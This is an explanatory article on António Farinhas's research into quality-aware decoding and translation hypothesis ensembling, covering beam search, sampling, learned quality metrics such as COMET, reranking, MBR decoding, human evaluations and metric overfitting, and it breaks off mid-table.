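# António Farinhas's work on quality-aware decoding and translation hypothesis ensembling

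## How translations were chosen before 2022: probability, search and quality metrics

Quality-aware decoding is a method for choosing the output of a machine translation system. A neural translation model can produce many different translations of one sentence, and most systems return the most probable one that a quick search can find. Quality-aware decoding instead collects a set of candidate translations, scores them with a separate program that estimates translation quality, and returns the one with the best score. The name comes from *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022). A 2023 study applied the idea to large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots, and called it translation hypothesis ensembling, which means turning several candidates into one final translation.

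António Farinhas worked on both studies as a doctoral researcher in Lisbon, at Instituto Superior Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações. He shared first authorship with Patrick Fernandes in 2022 and was first author in 2023, with José G. C. de Souza and André Martins as co-authors. Ricardo Rei, a co-author in 2022, is the principal developer of COMET, a quality metric central to that study, so the group was partly testing a new use for its own tool. Farinhas finished his doctorate in 2025 and is now an AI research scientist at the health-care company Sword Health, according to the company's page *António Farinhas*. Rei also works there. dblp's bibliography page *António Farinhas* lists a 2026 paper, *MindGuard*, with Farinhas as first author and Rei among the co-authors. The paper is about guardrail classifiers for mental health support, which are models that screen conversations for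 danger.

### Probability, one word at a time

A translation model writes from left to right. At each step it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the source sentence and the words already written. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sentence symbol, and the translation stops when that symbol comes up. The probability of a whole translation y₁ … yₙ of a source sentence x is the product of the step probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so the usual form adds logarithms:

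log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding looks for the translation that makes this sum as large as possible:

ŷ = argmax log P(y | x), over all possible translations y

No system can check every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 entries allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) note in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*.

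An invented example shows the alternatives. A model translates the Portuguese *Chove muito* ("it is raining a lot") into two English words. The probabilities for the first word are 0.50 for "It", 0.40 for "Heavy", 0.07 for "Rain" and 0.03 for "Fish". If the first word is "It", the second is "rains" (0.40), "pours" (0.35) or "drizzles" (0.25). If the first word is "Heavy", the second is "rain" (0.90) or "showers" (0.10).

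Greedy search takes the most likely word at each step, so it starts with "It" and ends with "It rains", which has a probability of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step, and the beam size is the number it keeps. With a beam size of 2, it extends both "It" and "Heavy" and finds "Heavy rain", which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Beam search is the standard approximation to MAP decoding.

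Plain sampling, also called "ancestral sampling", draws each word at random according to the probabilities, without any search. "Heavy rain" therefore comes up in 36% of draws and "It rains" in 20%. The weakness of this method is that it sometimes draws unlikely words. "Fish" is the first word in only 3% of draws, but a 3% chance of nonsense at each of 20 steps would spoil about 46% of sentences.

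Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, excludes the least likely words. At each step it keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. At p = 0.6, the value Fernandes and colleagues later used, it keeps only "It" and "Heavy" at the first step, with probabilities of 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 and 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44.

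| Translation | Plain sampling | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 36% | 44% |
| It rains | 20% | 30% |
| It pours | 17.5% | 26% |
| It drizzles | 12.5% | 0% |
| Heavy showers | 4% | 0% |
| Anything starting with "Rain" or "Fish" | 10% | 0% |

Beam search can also return all the translations left in the beam, not just the highest-scoring one. These candidates tend to resemble each other and vary less than translations sampled from the model.

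### Why researchers came to doubt probability

A wider beam usually finds more probable translations, but it improves quality only up to a point. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) widened the beam for eight language pairs. Quality peaked at a beam size between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian), then fell, mainly because the translations got shorter. Length normalisation, which divides a translation's score by its length, moved the peak to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still dropped beyond it. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) takes its title from this effect. Wider beams also produced more copies of the source sentence. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that these copies rose from 2.6% of English-to-French outputs at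 beam size 1 to 3.5% at beam size 20.

Stahlberg and Byrne replaced beam search with exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's log-probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. This makes exact search possible, though far too slow for practical use. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English-German translation model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only an end-of-sentence symbol. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, while beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search's output stayed usable because it missed the most probable translation in 57.7% of sentences.

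A stronger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. Excluding translations shorter than a quarter of the source still left many of the most probable translations less than half as long as the source. Length normalisation restored sensible lengths, but exact search with normalisation scored 36.4 BLEU, against 37.0 for an ordinary beam search of width 10 without it. Stahlberg and Byrne made this comparison on roughly half of the test set.

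The training data contained no empty translations. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) traced the result partly to label smoothing, a common technique for keeping models from becoming overconfident. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next word towards 1. Label smoothing sets the target slightly lower, at 1 − ε (they used ε = 0.1), and spreads the remaining ε over all the other words. This lowers the probability of each correct word, and the reductions add up over a long sentence, whereas an empty translation requires only one prediction. In their German–English model, smoothing lowered the average log-probability per word of a reference translation from −0.40 to −0.51. The total for a 20-word translation therefore fell from −8.0 to −10.2, while the empty translation fell only from −8.94 to −9.41 and became the more probable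 of the two.

By the same arithmetic, a 23-word translation would score lower than an empty one even without smoothing. When Shi and colleagues turned smoothing off, 43% of that model's outputs were empty, compared with 52.5% with it on (both at a beam size of 512). The larger cause seems to be that sentences of all lengths share the same end-of-sentence symbol, so the symbol keeps some probability even in first position, where it never occurs in training. When they gave each sentence length its own end symbol, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

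Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to the decision rule of choosing the most probable translation. A translation model spreads its probability over an enormous number of sentences, and the most probable one (the mode) may hold only a tiny fraction of the total. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On news text between English and German, the distinct translations among those samples covered on average 7% to 9% of the probability. The empty string, which can be the most probable single output, never appeared for most sentences, and where it did, it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples.

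Their samples also included better translations than beam search found. For English to German, a single random sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another word-matching measure, and beam search scored 34.9. An oracle, which uses the human translation to pick the best candidate, scored 35.7 with just 30 samples. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that the mode is a poor guide but looks for the causes of bad modes, in the hope that MAP-type methods can still be of some use. Whatever the cause of bad modes, the oracle's result showed that good translations were already among the samples, and a system needed some way to recognise them without a human translation.

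### Three kinds of quality metric

Researchers had been building such a tool to evaluate translation systems. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the field relies on automatic metrics to check whether a change to a system helped.

Lexical metrics compare a candidate with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence, and require no training. BLEU counts the word sequences in the candidate that also occur in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. chrF counts character sequences, which helps it match different forms of the same word (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU*). Both can score a correct paraphrase below a wrong translation. If the reference for *Chove muito* is "It is pouring", then "Heavy rain" shares no word with it, while "It drizzles", which is wrong, shares one.

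Learned metrics are neural networks that predict the score a human would give. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) takes the candidate and the reference as input. Its developers started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it first on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs, then on a much smaller set of human ratings. They made the synthetic pairs from Wikipedia sentences by blanking out words and refilling them, translating sentences into another language and back, and dropping words.

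COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source sentence. A multilingual language model turns the source, candidate and reference each into a list of numbers. A smaller network receives the products and differences of these lists and outputs a score, and training reduces the squared difference between this score and a human score. Rei, Stewart and colleagues trained versions on different kinds of human judgement, including how much editing a translation needed and the number and severity of errors an annotator marked. The 2022 study used a version trained on direct assessments, in which annotators rate a translation from 0 to 100.

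Quality estimation (QE) metrics such as COMET-QE score a candidate translation using only the source, without a reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built COMET-QE by removing the reference from COMET's input and shrinking the network to match, as described in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*. QE metrics can therefore score the output of translation systems in actual use, where no human translation is available.

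The case for learned metrics over BLEU is that they agree more often with human judges. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft ran the largest test in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). They gathered 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems and measured how often each metric ranked the same system higher in a pair as the judges did. Over 3,344 pairs, COMET agreed with the judges 83.4% of the time, its reference-free version 83.2%, BLEURT 80.0%, chrF 75.6% and BLEU 74.6%. Where the judges saw a statistically significant difference, COMET's agreement rose to 96.5% and BLEU's to 88.2%. The researchers were surprised that a metric with no reference came second, and this result matters most for later work.

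Kocmi and colleagues also suspected that relying on BLEU had done harm. Microsoft had used it to decide which of its own improved models to show to human judges. Among the models that passed this filter, BLEU agreed with the judges 99.4% of the time, more than any other metric. On comparisons with outside systems, which Microsoft had not filtered by BLEU score, it agreed 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. Developers had probably discarded models that people would have liked because they scored poorly on BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since nobody went back to judge the discarded models.

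Researchers were still slow to replace BLEU. Mathur and colleagues observed that it remained the default even though other metrics had beaten it in every round of the field's annual metrics competition. A survey cited by Kocmi and colleagues found BLEU in 98.8% of machine translation papers. According to the page *Ricardo Rei*, published by his employer, Sword Health, COMET has since become the research community's standard metric.

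Choosing among candidates means comparing translations of a single sentence, which is harder than comparing two systems over a whole test set. On pairs of English–German translations from the 2019 competition, Rei and colleagues report a rank correlation with human preferences of 0.435 for COMET and 0.248 for BLEU. This correlation is the number of pairs ordered correctly minus the number ordered wrongly, divided by the total, so COMET got about 72% of pairs right and BLEU about 62%. COMET still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, even though the competition had made the task easier by leaving out pairs whose human scores lay within 25 points of each other.

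Kocmi and colleagues also warned that metrics of this kind might inherit biases from their training data or reward fluency over accuracy, and that problems could arise if a translation system was trained on the same data as the metric used to grade it. Selecting translations by a metric can lead to a related problem, metric overfitting, in which the metric's score rises but human ratings do not improve.

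### What was missing in 2022

Reranking and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which choose among candidates by something other than raw probability, both date from the statistical systems that preceded neural ones. Reranking scores each candidate and takes the best, while MBR decoding takes the candidate most similar on average to the others. Eikema and Aziz later revived MBR decoding, using METEOR to measure similarity. On average it roughly matched beam search, and it did better where training data was scarce.

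Most of this work, however, optimised BLEU, METEOR or a similar lexical metric, as Fernandes and colleagues point out, so it shared those metrics' weakness at judging single sentences. Researchers had also studied reranking and MBR decoding separately, with different models and candidate lists, so it was impossible to tell which produced better translations. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google were testing learned metrics in MBR decoding at about the same time, but their comparison did not include reranking or QE metrics.

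## The 2022 study: ranking candidates with learned metrics

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues compared reranking and MBR decoding on the same translation models. They tested four rules for picking one translation from the set of candidates Y that a model generates for a source sentence x.

### The four ranking rules

Fixed reranking picks the candidate that a single QE metric scores highest:

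ŷ = argmax QE(x, y), over all candidates y in Y

If the QE metric scores candidates A, B and C for one sentence at 0.72, 0.65 and 0.80 (invented scores), fixed reranking returns C. This takes little compute because it needs only one metric call per candidate, but no other check catches errors that the metric misses.

Tuned reranking spreads the risk. It adds up several QE scores and the model's own log-probability, each multiplied by a weight:

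ŷ = argmax [w₀ log P(y | x) + w₁ QE₁(x, y) + … + w₄ QE₄(x, y)], over all candidates y in Y

The study used four QE metrics, including COMET-QE. It tuned the weights on a development set, a separate collection of sentences with human translations, so that the chosen candidates would score as high as possible on a reference-based metric such as COMET or BLEU. The method therefore needs references for tuning but not for translating new text.

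Ordinary neural-network training cannot find these weights, because it relies on small changes in a weight producing small changes in the result. Here a small change usually has no effect at all, until it suddenly makes a different candidate win. Suppose the log-probabilities are −4 for A, −3 for B and −8 for C, and the QE score has a fixed weight of 1. With a weight w on the log-probability, the totals are:

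- A: 0.72 − 4w
- B: 0.65 − 3w
- C: 0.80 − 8w

C wins when w is below 0.02, A when it is between 0.02 and 0.07, and B when it is above 0.07. Changing w between 0.02 and 0.07 therefore doesn't change the output.

Minimum error rate training (MERT), which Och (2003) introduced for statistical translation systems, uses this. Each total is a straight line in w, so the winner can change only where two lines cross. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) describe the procedure in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*. MERT finds the crossing points for every development sentence, merges them into one list, and calculates the total error in each interval between neighbouring points. It moves w into the interval with the lowest error, then repeats the process along another direction, changing one weight or several together. The search can get stuck at weights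 that are only locally best, so people usually run it from several starting points.

Some candidates do not rank first at any value of w, and MERT does not have to score them. This makes it practical to tune on slow metrics. According to *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013), researchers had found it feasible to ask human judges for the scores. Tuning a reranker is also simpler than tuning the statistical systems MERT was made for. New weights changed which candidates those systems produced, so they had to translate the development set again after each round. A reranker's weights apply only after the candidates exist, so one list per sentence is enough.

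MBR decoding does not need a QE metric. It compares candidates with each other, using a reference-based metric u, called the utility, and treating each candidate in turn as if it were the human reference:

ŷ = argmax (1/|Y|) Σ u(y, y′), summing over all y′ in Y

Ideally, the sum would cover every translation people might write, weighted by its likelihood. That distribution is unknown, so the sum uses the model's own candidates instead.

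Suppose the utility is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, A averages (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7, B averages 0.6 and C averages 0.5. MBR decoding therefore returns A, whereas fixed reranking returned C. Which choice is better depends on why C differs from the other two. If A and B share a mistranslation, their similarity has raised A's score despite the error, but if C is fluent but wrong, the QE metric has scored it too highly.

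The fourth rule combines two of the others: tuned reranking cuts the list down, and MBR decoding chooses among the survivors. The main attraction is cost, because the number of comparisons in MBR decoding grows with the square of the number of candidates. For an illustrative list of 200 candidates, the counts are:

| Ranking rule | Metric calls for 200 candidates |
|---|---|
| Fixed reranking, one QE metric | 200 |
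| Tuned reranking, four QE metrics | 800 |
| MBR decoding on the full list | 200 × 200 = 40,000 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR decoding on the best 50 | 800 + 50 × 50 = 3,300 |

These counts don't predict running time well, because some calls take much less time than others. Fernandes and colleagues found that tuned reranking of 100 candidates took about as long as MBR decoding on 50, although by the same count reranking needs 400 calls and MBR decoding needs 2,500. This is probably because COMET's language model has to process each sentence only once, and each comparison then needs only the smaller network. A metric that processes both sentences together, as BLEURT does, has to run in full for every pair.

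### Models, candidates and scores

The study tested large and small translation models. The large models, for English to German and English to Russian, were built for the 2019 round of WMT, the field's annual translation competition, and were tested on news text from the 2020 round. The small models, for English to German and English to French, used IWSLT17, a 2017 collection of transcribed talks. The group generated up to 200 candidates per sentence and varied the sampling method, ranking rule and metric, producing more than 150 systems per dataset. The baseline was beam search with a beam size of 5.

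Most ranking rules did worse than the baseline when the candidates came from plain sampling, which often produces a bad word somewhere in a long sentence. Candidates from beam search or nucleus sampling gave much better COMET scores than the baseline. The group chose nucleus sampling for the large models and beam search for the small ones.

Label smoothing seemed a likely cause of plain sampling's failure, since it makes wrong words more probable. To test this, the group trained a small model without it. Plain sampling improved considerably, but nucleus sampling got worse, and plain sampling still performed worse than nucleus sampling from the smoothed model. Nucleus sampling already removes unlikely words, which may be why training without label smoothing didn't help it. Later work has often used epsilon sampling, which drops every word whose probability is below a fixed threshold. *Quality-Aware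 Translation Models* (Tomani, Vilar and colleagues, 2023) calls it the leading sampling technique for MBR decoding.

On all four datasets, quality-aware decoding beat beam search according to both COMET and BLEURT. BLEU often pointed the other way. These are the scores for the large English–German model, with COMET as both the tuning target and the utility in the two-stage system:

| System | BLEU | COMET |
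|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.01 | 0.5795 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR decoding | 34.20 | 0.6418 |

The two-stage system reranked 200 candidates and passed 50 on to MBR decoding. COMET has the better record of agreement with human judges, but the system had also used COMET to help choose the translations being evaluated, so the group collected human ratings as well.

### Cutting the cost

Quality-aware decoding takes much more computation than beam search. Beam search with a beam of 5 produces one translation after a single search, while quality-aware decoding may generate 200 translations, run several neural networks over them and discard 199. For a service that has to answer in a fraction of a second, a better COMET score may not be worth the delay.

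One response is to teach the translation model about quality during training. Tomani and colleagues, most of them at Google, scored all 295.8 million English–German sentence pairs in their training data with a QE metric, MetricX-QE. They divided the pairs by score into ten groups of equal size and gave each group a label. In the version they call quality-aware prompting, they append the label to the source sentence. The model learns what translations with each label look like, so a user who wants a good translation attaches the top label. Decoding still takes one search, with no reranking.

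Professional annotators then marked the errors in the output under the MQM scheme, in which a lower score is better:

| System | MQM score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.81 |
| Ordinary model, reranking 1,024 candidates with MetricX-QE | 1.50 |
| Quality-aware prompting, one translation | 1.43 |

So a single translation came out slightly ahead of the best of 1,024. But much of the benefit seems to come from telling good training data from bad, and a simpler way to use that information is to delete the bad data. When the researchers deleted the worse half, the ordinary model's COMET score rose from 85.8 to 87.0 (on a later version of COMET, with a scale up to 100). Prompting then added only 0.3, compared with 1.3 on the full data. The method also moves a lot of computation into training, since a metric with 2 billion parameters has to process the whole corpus first.

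The same models reduced the number of utility calls MBR decoding needed. With quality-aware prompting, 5 candidates and 20 calls gave a COMET score of 86.9. The ordinary model needed 50 candidates and 2,450 calls to reach about the same score. Both counts exclude comparisons of a candidate with itself. A second version, in which the model writes the quality label after its own translation, did equally well with 5 candidates, but it had to sample 1,024 translations and keep the best 5, so it saved only utility calls. This version did worse than the ordinary model when used on its own to pick a translation, scoring 2.07 on MQM.

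Koneru, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, applied QE during decoding rather than to a finished list of candidates. This improved translation quality by up to 1.39 points on XCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET, compared with reranking a list using the best available QE models. They found it especially useful for translating whole documents, where the candidate lists tend to be poor.

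Other researchers kept the list and reduced the work of ranking it. For MBR decoding, they dropped weak candidates early, grouped similar ones, or averaged the candidates' numerical representations so that each candidate needed only one comparison. These methods no longer save much time with today's larger translation models. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) timed MBR decoding with 512 candidates on three recent models. Generating the candidates took 53.52 seconds per segment on average, while ranking them took 1.40 seconds, despite over 260,000 comparisons. A pruning method cut the ranking time to 0.33 seconds, which barely changed the total time.

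Their own method, QUIT, stops writing candidates once more of them no longer seem to help. It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight candidates, and the ranking rule records the best score so far.
2. The model adds eight more, and the rule records the best score again.
3. After eight such rounds, or 64 candidates, QUIT compares the highest and lowest of the recorded scores.
4. If they differ by no more than 0.001, it returns the current winner. Otherwise it starts another eight rounds, up to the limit of 512 candidates.

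Across 19 language pairs, this made MBR decoding 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast and QE reranking 3.43 to 4.12 times as fast. Most quality scores stayed statistically equivalent to those from the full list. However, the speedups are relative to a very large candidate list. At this setting QUIT cannot stop before 64 candidates, so it would not have sped up MBR decoding with a list of 50, like the one in the 2022 study. It also does not work directly with beam search, which does not produce candidates in successive batches.

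One of Chen and colleagues' results raises a doubt about large candidate lists in general. On the 2024 test set with Hy-MT2, the strongest of the three models, QUIT lowered the score on CometKiwi, the QE metric used for selection, from 0.8366 to 0.8317, but slightly improved the scores on all four other metrics. The extra candidates had apparently raised only the CometKiwi score. On the 2025 test set, scores improved on two of those four metrics and worsened on the other two.

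Generating the same number of candidates for every sentence is wasteful because some sentences need more than others. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and measured how quickly each sentence improved. With one translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the others were still improving.

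It is hard to know in advance which sentences those are. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated 8 candidates for every sentence and then expanded some of the lists to 256, using various signals to choose which. For MBR decoding, the best signal was how much the first 8 candidates differed in meaning, a measure taken from Farinhas's 2023 study. A signal modelled on QUIT's, whether the best score had stopped changing, did worse. A score can stay flat and still rise later, so QUIT will sometimes stop too soon. The researchers did not test whether their approach beats an equal split of the same total budget. In their MBR experiments, they measured the gain with COMET, which they had also used to choose the translations.

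## Human evaluation in 2022 and the problem of overfitting to the metric

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reports two human evaluations of whether the higher COMET scores meant better translations. Both covered beam search, a human reference and one system for each ranking rule: fixed reranking with COMET-QE, tuned reranking with COMET as the tuning target, MBR decoding with COMET as the utility, and the two-stage combination. Farinhas and his colleagues chose these metrics partly because they had produced the widest gap between learned and lexical scores, so overfitting was most likely to show up there.

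### Ratings from 1 to 5

For the first evaluation, the group used the freelancing site Upwork to hire professional translators who were native speakers of the target language. They rated translations of 300 randomly drawn sentences per language pair, none longer than 30 words. The competing translations of a sentence appeared side by side in random order, with duplicates removed. A score of 1 meant no overlap in meaning with the source, 3 meant the key information was right but the details differed, and 5 meant the same meaning in natural language.

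| System | Large model, English–German | Large model, English–Russian | Small model, English–German | Small model, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Fixed reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

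An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over beam search (p < 0.05).

Fixed reranking scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher than beam search on COMET in all four settings, but the translators rated it lower in all four. The difference in ratings was negligible for the small English–German model and large for English–Russian. This was metric overfitting, because COMET and COMET-QE have similar designs and choosing translations by COMET-QE raised their COMET scores without making them better.

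COMET ranked beam search last of the five systems in every setting. The translators ranked fixed reranking last in every setting, and so did BLEU. BLEU generally agrees less well with human judges, but nobody had used it to choose these translations. It was no safe guide either. For English–Russian, the two-stage system scored lower than beam search on BLEU (23.21 against 23.86), and the translators significantly preferred it. So a fall in BLEU alone does not prove overfitting. (Anyone checking the other scores in the paper should know that the chrF and BLEURT columns are swapped in the lower half of its results table, which covers the small models.)

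The small models gained more than the large ones, probably because they had more room to improve. For the small English–German model, tuned reranking closed nearly a third of the gap between beam search and the human reference.

### Counting errors with MQM

In the second evaluation, annotators marked individual errors under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. This is expensive, so the group limited it to the two large models. The annotators were professional translators and linguists from a community run by Unbabel, the translation company behind COMET. They classified each error as one of accuracy, fluency or style and rated its severity. Minor errors count 1 point, major errors 5 and critical errors 10.

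Beam search's English–Russian output had 17 minor, 239 major and 49 critical errors. At 1, 5 and 10 points each, these add up to 1,702 penalty points. With the same weights, fixed reranking had 2,083 points and the two-stage system had 1,131. A higher final MQM score is better, the reverse of the scale that Tomani and colleagues used.

| System | English–German, MQM score | English–Russian, MQM score | English–Russian, major errors | English–Russian, critical errors |
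|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 97.04 | 99.30 | 11 | 0 |
| Beam search | 95.66 | 79.78 | 239 | 49 |
| Fixed reranking | 93.47 | 76.25 | 254 | 80 |
| Tuned reranking | 96.20 | 85.97* | 141 | 45 |
| MBR decoding | 94.38 | 83.65 | 182 | 40 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 95.44 | 86.78* | 134 | 45 |

Fixed reranking again did worst. For English–Russian, the two systems with significant gains improved mostly by making fewer major errors, and they made about half as many word-choice mistakes as beam search. For English–German, the same two systems made fewer formality mistakes, such as using the wrong form of "you", but more word-choice mistakes.

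The paper's abstract states that quality-aware decoding "consistently outperforms" MAP-based decoding according to both human assessments and metrics, but the tables support a narrower claim. No ranking rule significantly improved the large English–German model in either evaluation, and MBR decoding alone scored below beam search in both. The text also lists the two-stage system among those with the highest MQM scores for both language pairs, but its English–German score in the table is slightly below that of beam search. Tuned reranking was the only rule that beat beam search in all six comparisons, three of them significantly. The paper reports no figures for agreement between annotators, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

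### Why the winner's score is too high

Some inflation is unavoidable when a system picks the highest of many imperfect scores. Suppose a model produces 100 equally good translations of a sentence, and the metric scores each one with a random error that follows a normal distribution centered on zero. The highest-scoring translation's score will be too high by 2.5 standard deviations on average, or about 2.7 with 200 candidates.

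This explains an inflated score but not a worse translation. If all 100 candidates are equally good, picking the one that scores highest by chance does no harm. The output can be worse than beam search's if the candidates are worse on average than the beam search translation and the metric isn't accurate enough to make up the difference. It can also be worse if the metric consistently scores translations with a particular fault too high.

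Even a modest bias of this kind has a large effect. If 10 of the 100 candidates mistranslate a name and the metric scores them one standard deviation too high, one of them ranks first about 53% of the time.

Mixing several metrics may help with both problems. Averaging four metrics with independent errors of equal size halves the random error, which cuts the inflation from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.25. If only one of the four overrates the mistranslated names, candidates with those names are chosen about 27% of the time instead of 53%. The benefit would be smaller with real metrics, because they are often trained on similar data and make some of the same mistakes.

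That could be why tuned reranking, with its four QE metrics, did well where COMET-QE alone did badly, though the 2022 study did not test this interpretation. Tuned reranking had another advantage, because the group had fitted its weights using human references.

### Wrong numbers and names

At about the same time, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found a bias of this sort. They used MBR decoding to expose a metric's faults. If it keeps choosing translations with a certain error, the metric probably penalises that error too lightly. They drew 100 plain samples per sentence from German–English and English–German models and compared the translations chosen under different utilities. With COMET, one chosen translation had a musician leaving a band in 1980, although the year was 1970 in the source and in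 most of the samples.

They then checked every number that seemed not to match the source. These are the shares of numbers that were really wrong:

| Utility | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (a variant of chrF) | 4.6% |
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 7.2% |
| COMET, trained on MQM scores | 16.6% |

Fernandes and colleagues used the version trained on direct assessments. Beam search matched the source's numbers better than MBR decoding did with any of these utilities, though plain sampling probably accounts for part of that difference.

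To measure the bias directly, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to human translations and recorded how far the COMET-based MBR score fell. The average drop was 0.232 for changing an ordinary noun, 0.068 for a name and 0.037 for a number. The order stayed the same when they compared translations with real references instead of samples, so noisy samples were not the only cause of the bias.

The two researchers then retrained COMET, adding about 61,000 examples with corrupted numbers and names, and lowered human scores, to its roughly 640,000 training examples. The retrained metric chose fewer translations with wrong numbers and names, but the better of the two lexical metrics still did better in every test. The human evidence is narrow because the researchers themselves checked the numbers and nobody rated the translations as a whole. The results therefore show that COMET has a specific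 bias, but not that its choices were worse overall.

### Mixing metrics, with human judges

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran the human evaluation needed to test combinations of metrics. They generated 128 translations per sentence with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them using single metrics or combinations. The simplest combination ranks all 128 candidates by each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. Raters marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, including Chinese–English and English–Hausa.

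Selecting translations by a single metric, whether by MBR decoding or by QE, generally did not beat greedy search. It was sometimes significantly worse, as when MBR decoding used MetricX, a learned metric from Google, for Chinese to English. The best system averaged the ranks from a broad mix of learned and lexical metrics. It beat greedy search overall (p < 0.001) and came first in five of the six language pairs.

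Selecting by one metric tended to trade accuracy for fluency. The MQM penalties for Chinese user reviews translated into English are one example (lower is better):

| System | Fluency errors | Accuracy errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.51 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 2.93 |
| Average rank over many metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 2.06 |

In one source sentence, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the item was out of stock. MetricX does not use the source, so it cannot detect a mistake that many candidates share.

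Earlier studies, including one by Tomani and colleagues, had found that raters preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency and style, which newer models already handle well. Gemini's greedy translations had lower error scores than the human references in all six language pairs. This fits the 2022 results, where the large English–German model had the least room to improve and gained the least. The evidence is limited because all the translations came from one model and only one rater judged each.

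The study also shows that a common precaution, choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another, can fail. Raters judged the translations chosen with MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, to be worse than those from greedy search, but several other learned metrics, including XCOMET and CometKiwi, scored them higher.

*QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which Farinhas co-wrote, responds to the problem differently, by drawing a varied set of good translations instead of searching for the one with the highest score. It uses the metric to define a probability distribution in which better-scoring translations are more likely, then samples from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a new translation and accepts or rejects it at random, with odds that depend partly on how its score compares with the current one's.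 This relies less on small differences in a noisy score, but a user who needs one translation still has to choose from the set.

### When the same metrics judge a competition

By 2024, metric-optimised systems were distorting public rankings. Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel, entered that year's WMT competition using MBR decoding with COMET. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. The paper calls the problem metric interference, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. All four authors worked at Unbabel, and two of them, Rei and Martins, also co-wrote the 2022 study.

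In their own English–Chinese test, choosing among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55. Choosing with BLEURT raised BLEURT and lowered COMET. For the other three language pairs, the two metrics moved in the same direction, but this is weak evidence against overfitting if they share the same errors. Human scores showed a similar distortion in the competition's English–Chinese track, where the Tower-v2 entry had higher COMET scores than its human ratings would predict, based on systems that had not used COMET.

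Pombal and colleagues also proposed a correction, MintAdjust. They train a model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that nobody selected with COMET. They then replace the suspect system's COMET scores with the predicted ones. To test it, they measured how closely each metric's confidence that one system beats another matched the human judges' confidence (1 is a perfect match), using only pairs of systems that included Tower-v2:

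| Evaluation method | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
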